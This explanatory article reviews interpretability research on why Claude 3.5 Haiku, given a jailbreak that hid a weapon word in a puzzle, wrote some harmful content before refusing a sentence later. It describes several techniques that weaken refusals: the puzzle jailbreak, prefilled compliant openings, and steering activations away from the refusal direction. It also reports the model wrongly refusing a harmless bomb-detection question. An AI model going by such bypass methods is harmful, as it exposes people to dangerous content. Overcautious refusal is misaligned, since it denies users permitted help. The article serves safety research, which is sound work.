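# How the pressure to finish a sentence can delay a language model's refusal

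## What does it mean for a model to refuse partway through an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon. A model that declines usually does so in its opening words. Occasionally, though, it starts to answer as if the request were harmless, finishes a first sentence that contains some of the harmful content, and then starts a new sentence with a word like "However" and declines to say more. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku during one such answer.

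A mid-response recovery is a switch from complying to refusing after the model has written part of its answer. Its refusal distance is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the refusal. The model has no finished draft to read over and withdraw, so explaining why this distance is sometimes a whole sentence starts with how the model produces text.

### How a model writes

Given the text so far, meaning the user's request plus whatever part of the answer already exists, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token a with score z(a),

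p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(b)/T) over all tokens b,

where T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model chooses. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop deletes a token. Once a compliant opening is in place, every later token depends on it, and models tend to extend whatever course the answer has taken. The name for this tendency is autoregressive consistency.

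The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores and on the temperature. If the first token of a refusal scores 3 points above the first token of a helpful answer, it is about 20 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but only about 4.5 times as likely at a temperature of 2. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, regardless of the size of the gap or the temperature. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks the token with the second-highest score.

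A model can refuse a prompt on one draw and answer it on the next. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran seven openly available models on 2,650 prompts, recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, and then sampled ten answers to each prompt. At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals survived sampling, ranging from 84% to 98% across models. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts drew at least one coherent answer in ten that did not refuse. Some of those answers were harmless, since about half of the prompts were ones that a model ought to answer.

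### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then turn it into a chat model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model to make the example replies more probable. In preference training, they use pairs of replies to the same request and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Some providers also run separate classifiers that screen requests or halt an answer from outside the model. The model itself refuses by writing tokens, as it does with any other output.

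Base models already refuse some harmful requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, gave harmful requests to three base models, and Llama-3-8B refused 48.0% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35.2% and Mistral-7B 15.6%. They then searched each model for a small set of neurons that would refuse on its own while the remaining neurons would comply. They found such sets with fewer than 1% of the neurons. On their own, these neurons refused every harmful request in the test, and the model without them refused none. These tests cannot show that the small set tells harmful requests from harmless ones, since a network that refused everything would score just as well. Independent searches on the same version of a model also found sets that overlapped by only about 26%, so there is no single set of refusal neurons to find.

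Post-training changes how a model represents refusal more than how it stores facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the locations of factual knowledge barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 or more in the Llama-3.1-8B family. The refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, changed more, and the base model's direction had little effect when applied to the post-trained model. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary text teaches a model many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning combines these into a more general internal signal for "harmful request", which is active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. As suggestive evidence, they found very few signals related to refusal in the catalogue of internal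 signals they derived from ordinary text alone.

A refusal is a sequence of tokens, and the model has to choose the first of them at some position in its answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku that token is very often "I". Refusals open so uniformly that Howard and colleagues could build a safeguard around their openings. Their software generates a few greedy tokens as a trial, checks them against a list of known refusal openings, and samples freely only if the trial stops matching. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%.

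Safety training mostly affects the start of an answer, a pattern researchers call shallow safety alignment. At that point, a refusal competes with other ways to begin. Later in the answer, the opening of a refusal has to beat whichever token would continue the current sentence. Completion pressure is the tendency to choose next tokens that keep that sentence grammatical and consistent with the text so far.

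Let h be the chance that a refusal begins at a given position, provided that none has begun before. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.1% at each of twenty tokens inside a sentence and 40% at the first token of the next one. The chance of a refusal inside the sentence is then about 2%, and nearly every refusal begins right after the full stop. Any model in which h is low within sentences and high between them will behave this way. This leaves open why h should differ so much from one position to the next.

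### Features and attribution graphs

Part of the explanation has to come from inside the network. These models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and MLP layers process the information at each position. The individual neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the same activity through a far larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are called features, and many of them stand for a recognisable concept. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages where it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. Refusal features are those whose activity makes the model more likely to decline. Other features track punctuation, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*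 (2026) lists several with labels such as "sentence boundaries". A feature often responds to more than its label suggests.

An attribution graph links features to explain how a model produced one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

1. They train a replacement model, in which features stand in for the MLP neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The substitute is imperfect: on a smaller test model, the best version agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easy cases.
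2. For the prompt under study, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The result matches the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt.
3. With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by a fixed weight between the two, so the researchers can follow the contributions back from the output token to the words of the prompt.
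4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

Lindsey and colleagues give a harmless example. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, a path leads from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the "Texas" features.

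### Interventions and blind spots

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test the hypothesis by removing, weakening or strengthening a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

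This kind of agreement is common but partial. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph assigned to one feature over another and the effect on the second of removing the first. They also disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences compounded in the layers after that.

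The method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs show which information moved between positions but not why it moved. This matters for late refusals because, when a model fails to refuse because evidence of harm never reaches the current token, the reason may lie in how attention was computed. Standard interventions have the same limitation unless the experimenter lets attention respond. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by breaking each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. That method still does not automatically show why attention did not go to other positions. Openly available tools have lagged behind, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, still held attention fixed.

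Graphs also show only active features, so by default they omit the inactive features that could explain why a refusal did not start mid-sentence. Researchers usually get around this by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which those features become active. Error nodes leave another gap because they feed into the graph but are themselves unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

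Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that computes such graphs for openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features.

### Prefilling

Prefilling is a much simpler experiment that doesn't require features. The experimenter fixes the first tokens of the answer and lets the model continue from them. The model's next-token probabilities are the same whether it sampled those tokens or a person typed them, so the experimenter can start it at any point in an answer. Sampling many continuations from that point and counting the refusals gives an estimate of how likely the model is to refuse there. Repeating this at each token shows where in the sentence a refusal becomes likely.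 Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they examined the likely continuations at successive points in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer.

Prefilling and interventions complement each other, since prefilling changes the text and lets the internal activity follow, while an intervention changes the activity and leaves the text alone. The weakness of prefilling is that the fixed opening may be one that the model would almost never write itself. The measured rate then describes how well the model recovers from that opening and carries no information about how often it gets there. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage at which a model processes the prompt before it writes anything, which is a different matter.)

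### Why the end of a sentence is different

After "Preheat the oven to 180", very few tokens make sense, and none of them begins a refusal. After a full stop, almost any sentence can follow, including one that starts with "However" or "I". Researchers measure this openness as entropy. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses the usual definition, which multiplies each token's probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally.

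At most positions in a text, the next token is nearly certain. In the reasoning text that *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) analyses, more than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and these were often the endings of words. The next token is much less predictable after a break in the text. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports entropy measurements from four reasoning models' incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems. Median entropy was between 0.59 and 1.01 just after a paragraph break, compared with 0.004 to 0.095 elsewhere. Paragraph breaks made up 2% to 3% of positions, but 18% to 35% of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of one.

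A paragraph break is a stronger division than a full stop, so those figures probably overstate the effect at ordinary sentence endings. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran English stories through one model, Qwen3-4B, and measured surprise, or how improbable the model had rated each next word. Surprise peaked just after a sentence ended, but most of this effect came from shifts in meaning between neighbouring words. After the researchers accounted for those shifts and for grammatical load, sentence endings helped only slightly to predict surprise. They helped much more to predict the geometry of the model's internal activity, which changed markedly where sentences ended.

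Having many plausible next tokens is not enough to make a model switch from answering to refusing. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had any part in planning the reasoning, and most of the others only varied the phrasing. A full stop relieves completion pressure, but autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue in line with earlier text, still makes another compliant sentence likely. For the model to refuse, its refusal features have to outweigh that tendency.

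The punctuation may also contribute. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that models often store important information on full stops and line breaks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the reply. When the same model writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words can become active on the line break before the second line. In one such couplet, changing those features altered the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break, not at any later token.

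## Why did Claude 3.5 Haiku finish its sentence before refusing?

Lindsey and colleagues traced a late refusal that began with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, how to make a weapon, but hid the dangerous word in a puzzle. The model first wrote the puzzle's solution as a one-word sentence. It then completed a second sentence, which restated the request and gave some harmful content, before starting a third with "However" and declining to give details.

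The refusal came late partly because the features for a harmful request stayed weak until the model had restated the request in its own words. Even once those features were strong, the model usually finished its sentence before refusing. Lindsey and colleagues could trace more of why the model recognized the harmful request late than of why it finished the sentence.

### The same request without the puzzle

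When a user asks for the same thing outright, the model refuses at once, beginning as usual with "I". Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for that token. The word for the weapon activates a cluster of features about weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features specific to making the weapon, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features that track the format of a user-assistant conversation, activate the harmful-request and refusal features, which raise the score of "I".

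The combination in the middle of this chain matters most for explaining the late refusal. According to the researchers, a refusal requires something to connect the weapon to a request to make one, and activity about the weapon as a topic isn't enough.

### Spelling a word without representing its meaning

By contrast, in the graph for the model's first token on the puzzle prompt, several groups of features each picked out one piece of the solution from one part of the puzzle. Working in parallel, each group raised the score of outputs that contained its piece, and their combined effect favoured the correct word over all others. The groups did not feed into any feature in the graph that represented the weapon, so the harmful-request features had nothing to respond to.

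The model almost always got the start of the word right, but with a probability of about 10% it went on to a wrong ending. Such errors are easier to explain if the model was assembling letters than if it already had the whole word in some internal form. One group of features didn't fit this account because it made no positive contribution to the finished word, and Lindsey and colleagues call its behaviour surprising. The graph also can't rule out a representation of the weapon that the replacement model failed to capture, because any such representation would be in the error nodes.

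### Why the model did not refuse once the word was there

Once the model had written the word, it had no puzzle left to solve. It put a full stop after the word and could have refused there, but it restated the request instead. Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for the tokens of the restatement and found mostly simple processes, such as copying earlier text and following grammar. No strong path in those graphs led towards a refusal.

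The graphs show only active features, so they could not explain why the refusal features were inactive. The researchers therefore looked for harm-related features that were active on the puzzle word and compared each one's activity there with its maximum on the direct request. They found two plausible candidates, which reached about 30% and 10% of their maximums.

There was little more sign of harm at earlier positions. On the puzzle prompt, two harm-related features reached only about 2% of their level on the direct request. One was on the line breaks before the reply, and the other was on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A less specific feature on the same marker, often related to refusal, reached 30%. Another feature, active on the puzzle's instruction, responds most strongly to making weapons but also, more weakly, to making other things.

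Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that the model had represented the topic and the request but had not combined them. Weapon features were active on the puzzle word, and features for a how-to request were also active. Attention should have combined the two to activate the features for making the weapon. It apparently did not, since those features were inactive on the puzzle word and became active a few tokens later, on the model's own restatement.

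To test this, the researchers activated one of the features for making the weapon at the puzzle word, at ten times the strength it later reached in the restatement. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. The researchers then activated features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. Refusal never became the most likely outcome. Its probability rose from negligible to 6%, although the model did sometimes refuse before the next sentence.

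Both kinds of feature concern the same weapon, but only the kind that includes making it was enough to make refusal the most likely outcome. This supports the hypothesis by showing that the missing feature would have been sufficient for a refusal, but it doesn't show that the feature's absence caused the delay. The feature was also set to ten times its later activity, which is a large intervention. In a separate case study on invented answers, Lindsey and colleagues take the need for large interventions as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The model can also refuse by another route. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a variant of the puzzle that the model refused without any visible feature specific to making the weapon.

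### After the restatement

By the end of the restated request, the features for making the weapon were about 80% as active as they were on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies at this point, one to refuse and the other to complete the explanation the model had begun. Completing it was more likely, and the model had only about a 5% chance of writing "I" next and continuing into a refusal.

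A token with a probability of 5% has odds of 19 to 1 against it. Under the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, its score would have to rise by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9, for the token to reach 50% if all other scores stayed the same. On the direct request, slightly higher activity in the same features leads to a refusal from the first token. Having about a fifth less activity is a poor explanation for so large a difference, so most of it presumably comes from the half-written sentence.

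The model's next word was a verb, after which it could still refuse without breaking off the sentence. It had a 56% probability of going straight to the first specific detail, but in about 30% of continuations it gave the verb a vague object and added a clause in which it declined to be specific. If every answer that had not already turned to refusal reached this verb, about one answer in three would have turned to refusal by this point (1 − 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34).

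Once the model had written the first specific detail, refusals became very rare. The researchers manually checked the plausible alternative tokens at each later position. Whichever one the model chose, it was very likely to continue the harmful content until a comma ended the clause or a full stop ended the sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to grammar and self-consistency together, and the term "completion pressure" covers both. Their figures suggest that grammar alone would not be enough. In 30% of continuations after the verb, the model declined to be specific by adding a relative clause. English allows a relative clause after almost any noun, so such a clause would still have been grammatical after the first detail. But by then the answer was specific, and the clause would have contradicted it.

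*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes the case as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. According to the summary, many features push the model to finish a sentence even when it detects that it should refuse. That fits the stretch from the restatement to the full stop. Anthropic also writes that the model recognised the dangerous request "well before" it managed to change course, but this overstates the gap, because the model recognised the request late and the delay lasted only for the rest of one sentence.

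### What happened at the full stop

At the start of the third sentence, "new sentence" features and features related to harmful requests together raised the score of "However". The "new sentence" features are active on punctuation such as full stops. The harmful-request features received input from the features for making the weapon, which were active on the model's own restatement, so the refusal drew on evidence of harm in text the model had written.

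At the first full stop, after the puzzle word, the model had only weak harm-related activity, and it carried on. After the restatement, harm-related activity was strong, but the model was mid-sentence, and the probability of a direct refusal was about 5%. The model refused at the second full stop, where the sentence had ended and harm-related activity was strong. This is the pattern one would expect if refusal depended on both conditions, though a single answer is weak evidence.

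Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to track sentence endings all the time. In the April issue, Anthropic also examined the ten features, out of 30 million, that are active on the most tokens. The researchers could suggest meanings for six, and labelled one "unlikely to end sentence" and another "possible ends of sentences/clauses". These two are nearly independent, so the model does not simply turn one sentence-ending signal up and down. Anthropic did not connect either feature with refusals.

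The graph for "However" also contained a cluster of refusal features that lowered that word's score and favoured a direct refusal beginning with "I", so two ways of refusing competed even at the sentence boundary.

### Switching off the "new sentence" features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the role of the "new sentence" features by setting their activity to zero, and the result depended on how they treated attention.

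- With attention patterns frozen at their original values, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly.
- With attention patterns free to respond to the change, the model went on complying.

In the frozen version, the model still refuses without the "new sentence" features but words the refusal differently, so the features seem to affect only style. In the free version, they seem necessary for this refusal.

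The reason lies in how attention works. Each attention layer contains many units called heads. For the current token, a head gives a score to each position in the text so far, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In symbols, the head adds

the sum over positions p of A(p) × V(x(p)),

where x(p) is the internal activity at position p, V is a fixed transformation that selects what to copy, and A(p) is the weight on that position.

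An attribution graph treats every attention weight A(p) as a constant. When the researchers removed the "new sentence" features with attention frozen, only the kinds of effect that the graph can represent remained, and those concerned the choice between "However" and "I". When they unfroze attention, removing the features could also change the attention weights, and only then did the refusal disappear. The features must therefore make the refusal possible by affecting the attention weights, which the graph cannot show.

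An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, at the start of the new sentence, one head gives a score of 3 to the position where the model restated the request and a score of 1 to each of ten other positions. Softmax assigns about 42% of the head's attention to the restatement. If the "new sentence" features supply 2 of those 3 points, removing them cuts the share to about 9%, and much less evidence of harm reaches the current token. In the frozen version of the experiment, the share stays at 42% even when the features are removed.

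Lindsey and colleagues did not establish this mechanism. The "new sentence" features might instead draw heads away from the unfinished explanation, weakening the pull to continue it, and the experiment would come out the same way in either case. The researchers conclude only that the key mechanism does not show up in their graphs and seems to depend importantly on how attention patterns form. This fits their earlier intervention, in which turning on the feature for making the weapon produced a refusal only when they let attention patterns change. They also found that the model refused later when sentence endings were unavailable.

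These experiments have an advantage over many of the paper's other interventions because they test whether the model refuses or complies, which shows up in what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output because their usual technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement between graph and model before that layer.

### How much one case can support

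All of this evidence comes from one model and one prompt, and the behaviour is sensitive to the wording. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the puzzle slightly, for example by swapping one word for another, the model refused with high probability straight after restating the request. The 5% and 30% figures apply only to the original wording, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses late in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it.

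Human judgement also shaped the account, because the researchers labelled the features by hand and grouped related ones into clusters such as "new sentence" and "harmful request". They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not choose groups to suit the results. A cluster can still combine features with somewhat different functions, and the researchers describe their labels as very rough.

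The researchers also estimate that their method worked on about a quarter of prompts, and this case comes from that quarter. Anthropic reports that it takes a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, so researchers can't easily check hundreds of late refusals for the same pattern.

These problems affect the behavioural findings less than the account of the features, because anyone with access to the model's probabilities could measure how often it turns to refusal at each token without a replacement model or feature labels. Those measurements support the claim that, on this prompt, refusals became very rare in the middle of the sentence and possible again at its end. The claim that "new sentence" features enable the refusal depends on the intervention with attention unfrozen, and how they do so remains unexplained.

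### Later work on attention

Anthropic has since developed tools that could trace the missing step, but its main publications on them cover other behaviours, not this refusal.

Four months after the original study, Kamath and colleagues published their method for splitting attention scores between pairs of features. For a head that attends from position q to position k,

score(q, k) = the sum over i and j of a(i, q) × a(j, k) × w(i, j), plus terms for bias and error,

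where a(i, q) is the activity of feature i at the attending position, a(j, k) is the activity of feature j at the attended position, and w(i, j) is a weight that depends on the head. At the start of a new sentence, a "new sentence" feature would appear on the attending side. Setting it to zero would delete every term that contains it, and the size of those terms would show which earlier positions lost attention as a result.

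The method also records how much each head contributed to each link in a graph. The early graphs summed the contributions of all heads, so a researcher could not tell which heads to examine. To separate these contributions, Kamath and colleagues had to use a different kind of feature, which reads a layer's whole internal state, and accept links that may hold only for the specific prompt.

One of their examples shows the kind of experiment that studying the refusal would require. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a short text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that "Sally" in the output came from "Sally" in the text. The new method showed that the heads involved attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from the attended token, but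 only within the attention computation of a selected group of roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

The researchers suspect they needed to change so many heads because others compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect. A similar test on the late refusal would also have to account for compensation, especially since the interesting result there appeared only when attention patterns were free to change. Besides repetition, the study covers opposites, multiple-choice questions and judgements about whether a statement is correct.

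The November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presents the closest later work on harm, with preliminary results from the same model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the researchers' two-option questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, so the model still represented the answer internally.

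The failure arose in attention heads that normally find the correct option and copy its letter forward. When the user had stated a harmful purpose, a refusal feature at the attending position interacted with harm-detection features at the attended positions and lowered the attention scores. In one of the heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, even when it was suppressed only where a subset of heads in the middle layers computed their attention.

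This result makes the hypothesis about the late refusal more plausible, because it shows that a refusal feature in the same model can change an answer by changing where heads attend. But the account is incomplete, since suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, and errors that the features fail to capture also interacted with the refusal feature. The setting also differs from the jailbreak. Here the model had the evidence of harm from the start and had to choose one letter, whereas the jailbreak depends on whether such evidence affects the next token in the middle of a sentence. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as they would a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

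By May 2026, the general problem was still open. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, presented a tool for inspecting individual attention heads, again using Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that researchers can break MLP layers into interpretable features but do not know how to do the same for attention layers. One head in their study did at least three unrelated jobs. It linked the parts of a year, linked the parts of a long word, and linked line breaks to earlier line breaks. On years, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

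An attention head's weights add up to 1, so positions compete for attention, and a head could in principle attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and they note that this method would miss any logic that depends on the competition. If a head favours the current clause until the sentence ends and evidence of harm afterwards, the method would miss that behaviour.

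Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully decomposing models into understandable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think at different levels of abstraction. Its new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which could still include a refusal that comes a sentence late.

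## Can the same pressure keep a model refusing?

Completion pressure favours whatever sentence is under way, so it should also make it hard for a model to abandon a refusal that it should never have started. The first evidence came from "Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak", a short note by Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey that Anthropic published in April 2025 with a warning that the results are preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a variant of the weapon puzzle in which the word "bomb" appeared as separate letters, and it refused from the first token. The researchers had meant to use this prompt only for comparison. They had expected it to fall somewhere between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, so that they could compare the graphs to find what had allowed the model to comply.

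### A refusal that described the wrong request

Part of the graph for the refusal's opening "I" looked familiar. The letters activated features for the word they spelled, which activated harmful-request and refusal features. But the researchers found no feature that seemed specific to making a bomb, and the refusal of the direct request had depended on that link. The word "make" contributed only weakly, through one early feature.

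If "make" hardly mattered, the model should still refuse when the word is replaced. The researchers kept the separate letters but asked a harmless question, how to detect a bomb. The model refused again in almost the same words, saying that it did not give advice about creating explosives or weapons. It gave the same reply to a shorter version of the question and also suggested counselling for thoughts of violence.

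The model answered the question both when the researchers spelled the word normally and when they hid it in the original puzzle. The topic was the same each time, so the separate letters must have contributed to the refusal.

### How the opening words may have chosen the topic

The user had not asked to create anything, so the researchers computed a second graph for the word "creating" in the refusal. They used it to trace the word to the concept of a bomb from earlier in the text and to a tendency to name something harmful that the model would refuse.

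The researchers think the model had already committed to declining something and needed an object to finish the sentence. Detecting a bomb was an unlikely choice because the model does not normally refuse to discuss it, while making one fitted both the sentence and the topic. The researchers conclude that grammatical coherence "cuts both ways" because the pressure that kept the model complying mid-sentence in the earlier case kept it refusing in this one.

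They tested this with two interventions, each at a strength of −10 times, which is much stronger than switching the features off.

- Suppressing the group of features for saying "bomb" cut the activity of the group for saying "making" to 1% of its original level. The model now declined to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which it does refuse and which has nothing to do with bombs.
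- Suppressing the "assistant refusing" group removed the activity of the "making" group entirely. The model continued with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the harmless question.

Together these results suggest that the bomb features supplied the subject and the refusing features restricted it to something worth refusing. In the second result, the words "bomb detection" came after an opening that had already announced a refusal, so the finished sentence presumably still refused, but described the request correctly. Even with the refusing features pushed far below zero, the half-written sentence left little room for anything but a refusal.

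### Written words or lasting refusal features?

A simpler possibility is that the refusal features became active when the model read the request and stayed active. The opening words would then be a by-product of those features and add no pressure of their own. The second intervention fits this explanation too, because refusal features active from the start would also favour a topic that the model refuses.

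One experiment could separate the effect of the refusal's opening words from that of the suspicious spelling. A researcher could take the normally spelled question, which the model answers, prefill the refusal's opening words, and check whether the model still goes on to mention creating weapons. If it did, the opening words would be enough to produce that continuation without the suspicious spelling. Anthropic does not report this test.

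In other models, text already written can keep the rest of an answer consistent with it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a base model open with an apology, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.5% to 89.1%. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a fixed compliant opening stops a chat model from refusing. A base model with no safety training depended on the opening in the same way, which suggests that the effect comes from ordinary conditioning on earlier text.

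In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 100 harmful requests that it always refused. They pushed the model's internal activity away from the refusal direction. The model then complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was left in place, and with 70% when the reasoning was removed. This suggests that the written reasoning helped keep the model refusing. The main results include no run in which the researchers removed the reasoning but left the activity alone, so part of the rise could come from the removal itself.

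These studies make the researchers' reading of the bomb question plausible, but they can't show how much of that refusal came from its opening words. The two explanations may also overlap, since the words "I do not provide" could help keep the refusal features active.

### What started the refusal

The pressure to complete a sentence cannot explain why the model began to refuse, because there was no sentence to complete at the first token. The graph did not explain it either. One "bomb" feature did promote several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally spelled detection question, which the model answered. When the researchers set that feature aside and traced back from the earliest harmful-request features, they mostly reached unexplained error nodes.

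The researchers speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training. A feature for disguised text that fed the harmful-request features would have supported this, but they found none. Tests of the model's answers alone confirmed that the spelled-out prompt made it more likely to refuse, although the note gives no rates.

The finding that no feature for making a bomb took part also depends on how the researchers labelled the features. In the public examples, a few of the features seem to be about making bombs, but the researchers argue that those examples came from too narrow a collection of text. One such feature reached 89% of its reference level on a request to make a bomb, but 115% on a username containing the word and 114% on a question about its slang meaning.

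Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found experimental support for the idea that superficial features of a request can trigger a refusal. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety answers were written. They then tested the models on sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, including XSTest. The figures below show how often Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with the XSTest requests.

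| Form of the safety answers in training | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal sentence first, then the reason | 39% |
| Stock refusal sentence at the end | 60% |
| Refusal sentence in 15 different wordings, then the reason | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 44% |
| Reason only | 71% |

On two sets of plainly harmful requests, all five versions of the model complied with between 2% and 6%.

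The result for "Thank you for asking!" matters most for completion pressure. Because the phrase is a complete sentence that almost anything can follow, grammar can't explain why the model made nearly as many mistaken refusals with it as with a stock refusal. More likely, the model learned to associate a fixed opening with risky-sounding words in the request, and then with the reasons for refusing that always followed in training.

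In a further test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training answers whose requests contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or more when they chose a different word. If Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to associate separated letters with refusing in a similar way, this would explain why it refused the harmless question, but nobody has checked.

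### Do models recover from a mistaken refusal?

A model can change course after a full stop, as it did in the late refusal. In the detection examples, the model continued refusing after the first full stop. It recommended contacting the police in one case and counselling in the other, and it never explained how to detect a bomb.

The model's own mistake may have made it harder to recover. In the late refusal, the harmful-request features drew on the model's restatement of the request. Here, the model had just wrongly written that the request was about creating explosives. If that sentence activated the same features, they were responding to evidence of harm that the user never supplied. This is a guess based on the earlier case, and the researchers did not make a graph of the second sentence.

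Refusals that turn into help seem to be rare in other models too. Howard and colleagues built a safeguard around refusal openings, and it would raise a false alarm for any answer that opened like a refusal and later became helpful. Across their seven models, at most 1.9% of non-refusals set it off. This only indirectly limits how often mistaken refusals turn into help, because the answers stopped at 128 tokens and the percentage is a share of all non-refusals, not of mistaken refusals.

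Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, came closer by making one reasoning model continue from another's reasoning. On XSTest's harmless requests, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 97.2% for helpfulness and a more cautious 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.0%. The larger model's score fell to 88.0% when it continued from the smaller one's reasoning. The smaller model scored 84.8% when started the same way. If these scores are shares of requests, and the larger model failed only on requests that the smaller one also failed, it helped with only about one in five of the smaller model's failures.

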